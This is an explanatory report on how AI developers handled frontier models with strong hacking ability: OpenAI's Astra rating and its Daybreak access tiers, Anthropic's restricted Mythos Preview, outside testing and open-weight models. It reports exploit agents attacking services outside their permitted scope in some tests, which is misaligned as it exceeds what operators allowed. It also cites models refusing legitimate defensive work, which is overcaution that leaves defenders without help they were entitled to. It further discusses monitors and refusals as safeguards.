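Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did. But they say attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers were pursuing too. Anthropic therefore wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

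Todd reported that Anthropic widened access in October by merging Glasswing into a broader system of access tiers. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had found the generally available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, so keeping Mythos Preview restricted would have hindered attackers less than it did in April.

The comparison with Astra is evidence against the idea that written thresholds determine what developers do. OpenAI began a public release two days after concluding that its model had crossed its written threshold, while Anthropic, which had no written threshold, kept its model from the public for months. OpenAI let the public use Astra for other work while trying to block dangerous uses, so its approach depends on refusals and monitors working. Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy partners, which meant withholding harmless uses from everyone else. Neither method would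 help much against someone who stole the weights.

### Access for defenders

Daybreak Blue is one of two tiers in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security professionals. When OpenAI expanded the program in August, the tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and checking patches. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that the model can still refuse some requests that would be equally useful to attackers.

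Daybreak Red gives vetted users models trained for security work. It first offered GPT-5.6-Cyber and then gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber. Users can write exploits with these models and confirm that a flaw is dangerous. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* describes additional identity checks, tighter account security, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behavior.

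The two tiers can give very different results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. A defender with Blue can still look for flaws and check patches, but may struggle to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

Defenders had already complained to AI companies about frequent refusals. Some researchers now say that the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions will block some legitimate defensive work. The company said it expected the restrictions to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended,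 and that it planned to expand access.

A model trained to write exploits must also stay on its assigned target. According to The Hacker News, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the permitted scope in 99.93 percent of tests, up from 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is a drop from about 55 violations per thousand tests to fewer than one. The tests are OpenAI's own, and a company running thousands of such agents could still expect some violations.

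Privacy concerns may deter some defenders, since their sessions can contain details of unpatched flaws. The Hacker News reports that from November 29 OpenAI planned to use material from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and safeguards, even if users had turned off the general setting that allows this. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that Daybreak customers can continue to opt out. Both reports could be true if OpenAI offers a separate opt-out or treats business accounts differently.

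### Who checks the developer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Nobody outside the company has to agree with a rating. Outside tests take place when OpenAI considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible". The Forum concedes that developers also have to judge for themselves what words such as "significant" mean.

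Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. It found zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of them let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

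Irregular's results fit poorly with OpenAI's account of breaking into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer agents, or defined "fully hardened" more strictly. OpenAI could have cited these results to justify keeping Astra at High, but it chose the higher rating, so self-assessment doesn't seem to have made it lenient in this case. A developer might be less candid if the higher rating meant a delay of a year instead of a few weeks, and readers know of Irregular's results from OpenAI's own summary.

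Developers can also change the rules they apply. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and removed the levels below High. OpenAI said in the revision that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But on August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September designation used the cyber thresholds from April 2025, so OpenAI didn't change them to suit Astra.

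OpenAI presents the rewrite as a tightening of its standards. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from sandboxed research to public release. Frameworks have to change as developers learn more, and the 2025 version did not set out the Critical standard. A developer could answer much of the objection to the rewrite by applying the old wording to any model already in testing and the new wording only to later ones.

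### Release, rivals and open models

An if-then commitment requires delay only when the safeguards aren't ready, and Karnofsky didn't treat the tripwire as an automatic ban, so a release two days after a Critical rating doesn't prove that the threshold achieved nothing. OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with paused work until it met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her saying the pause would last "as long as it takes".

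OpenAI held work back, at what it called great cost. It hasn't said when it would otherwise have released Astra, and the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so it is unknown how long the threshold itself delayed the release. Whether the safeguards work is a better test of the decision, but most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

Under its framework, OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far safeguards can fall, but the least careful developer could still lead others to loosen theirs somewhat, because each could argue that its own restrictions no longer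 made much difference.

Open models are the hardest case because no developer can monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own machines. Restricting a closed model can therefore only give defenders a head start. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, which gives a rough idea of how long that head start might be. The lead over open models is probably longer, since they usually trail the best closed ones.

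The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If a restricted model finds 1,000 severe flaws at once and an open model able to find the same flaws appears six months later, maintainers who fix 50 a month will have 700 left when the open model arrives, while those who fix 150 a month will have 100 left. Anthropic's ledger listed fewer than one in twenty of the reported findings as fixed by November, though it misses many repairs. At a similar pace, most of the flaws would remain unfixed when an open model caught up.
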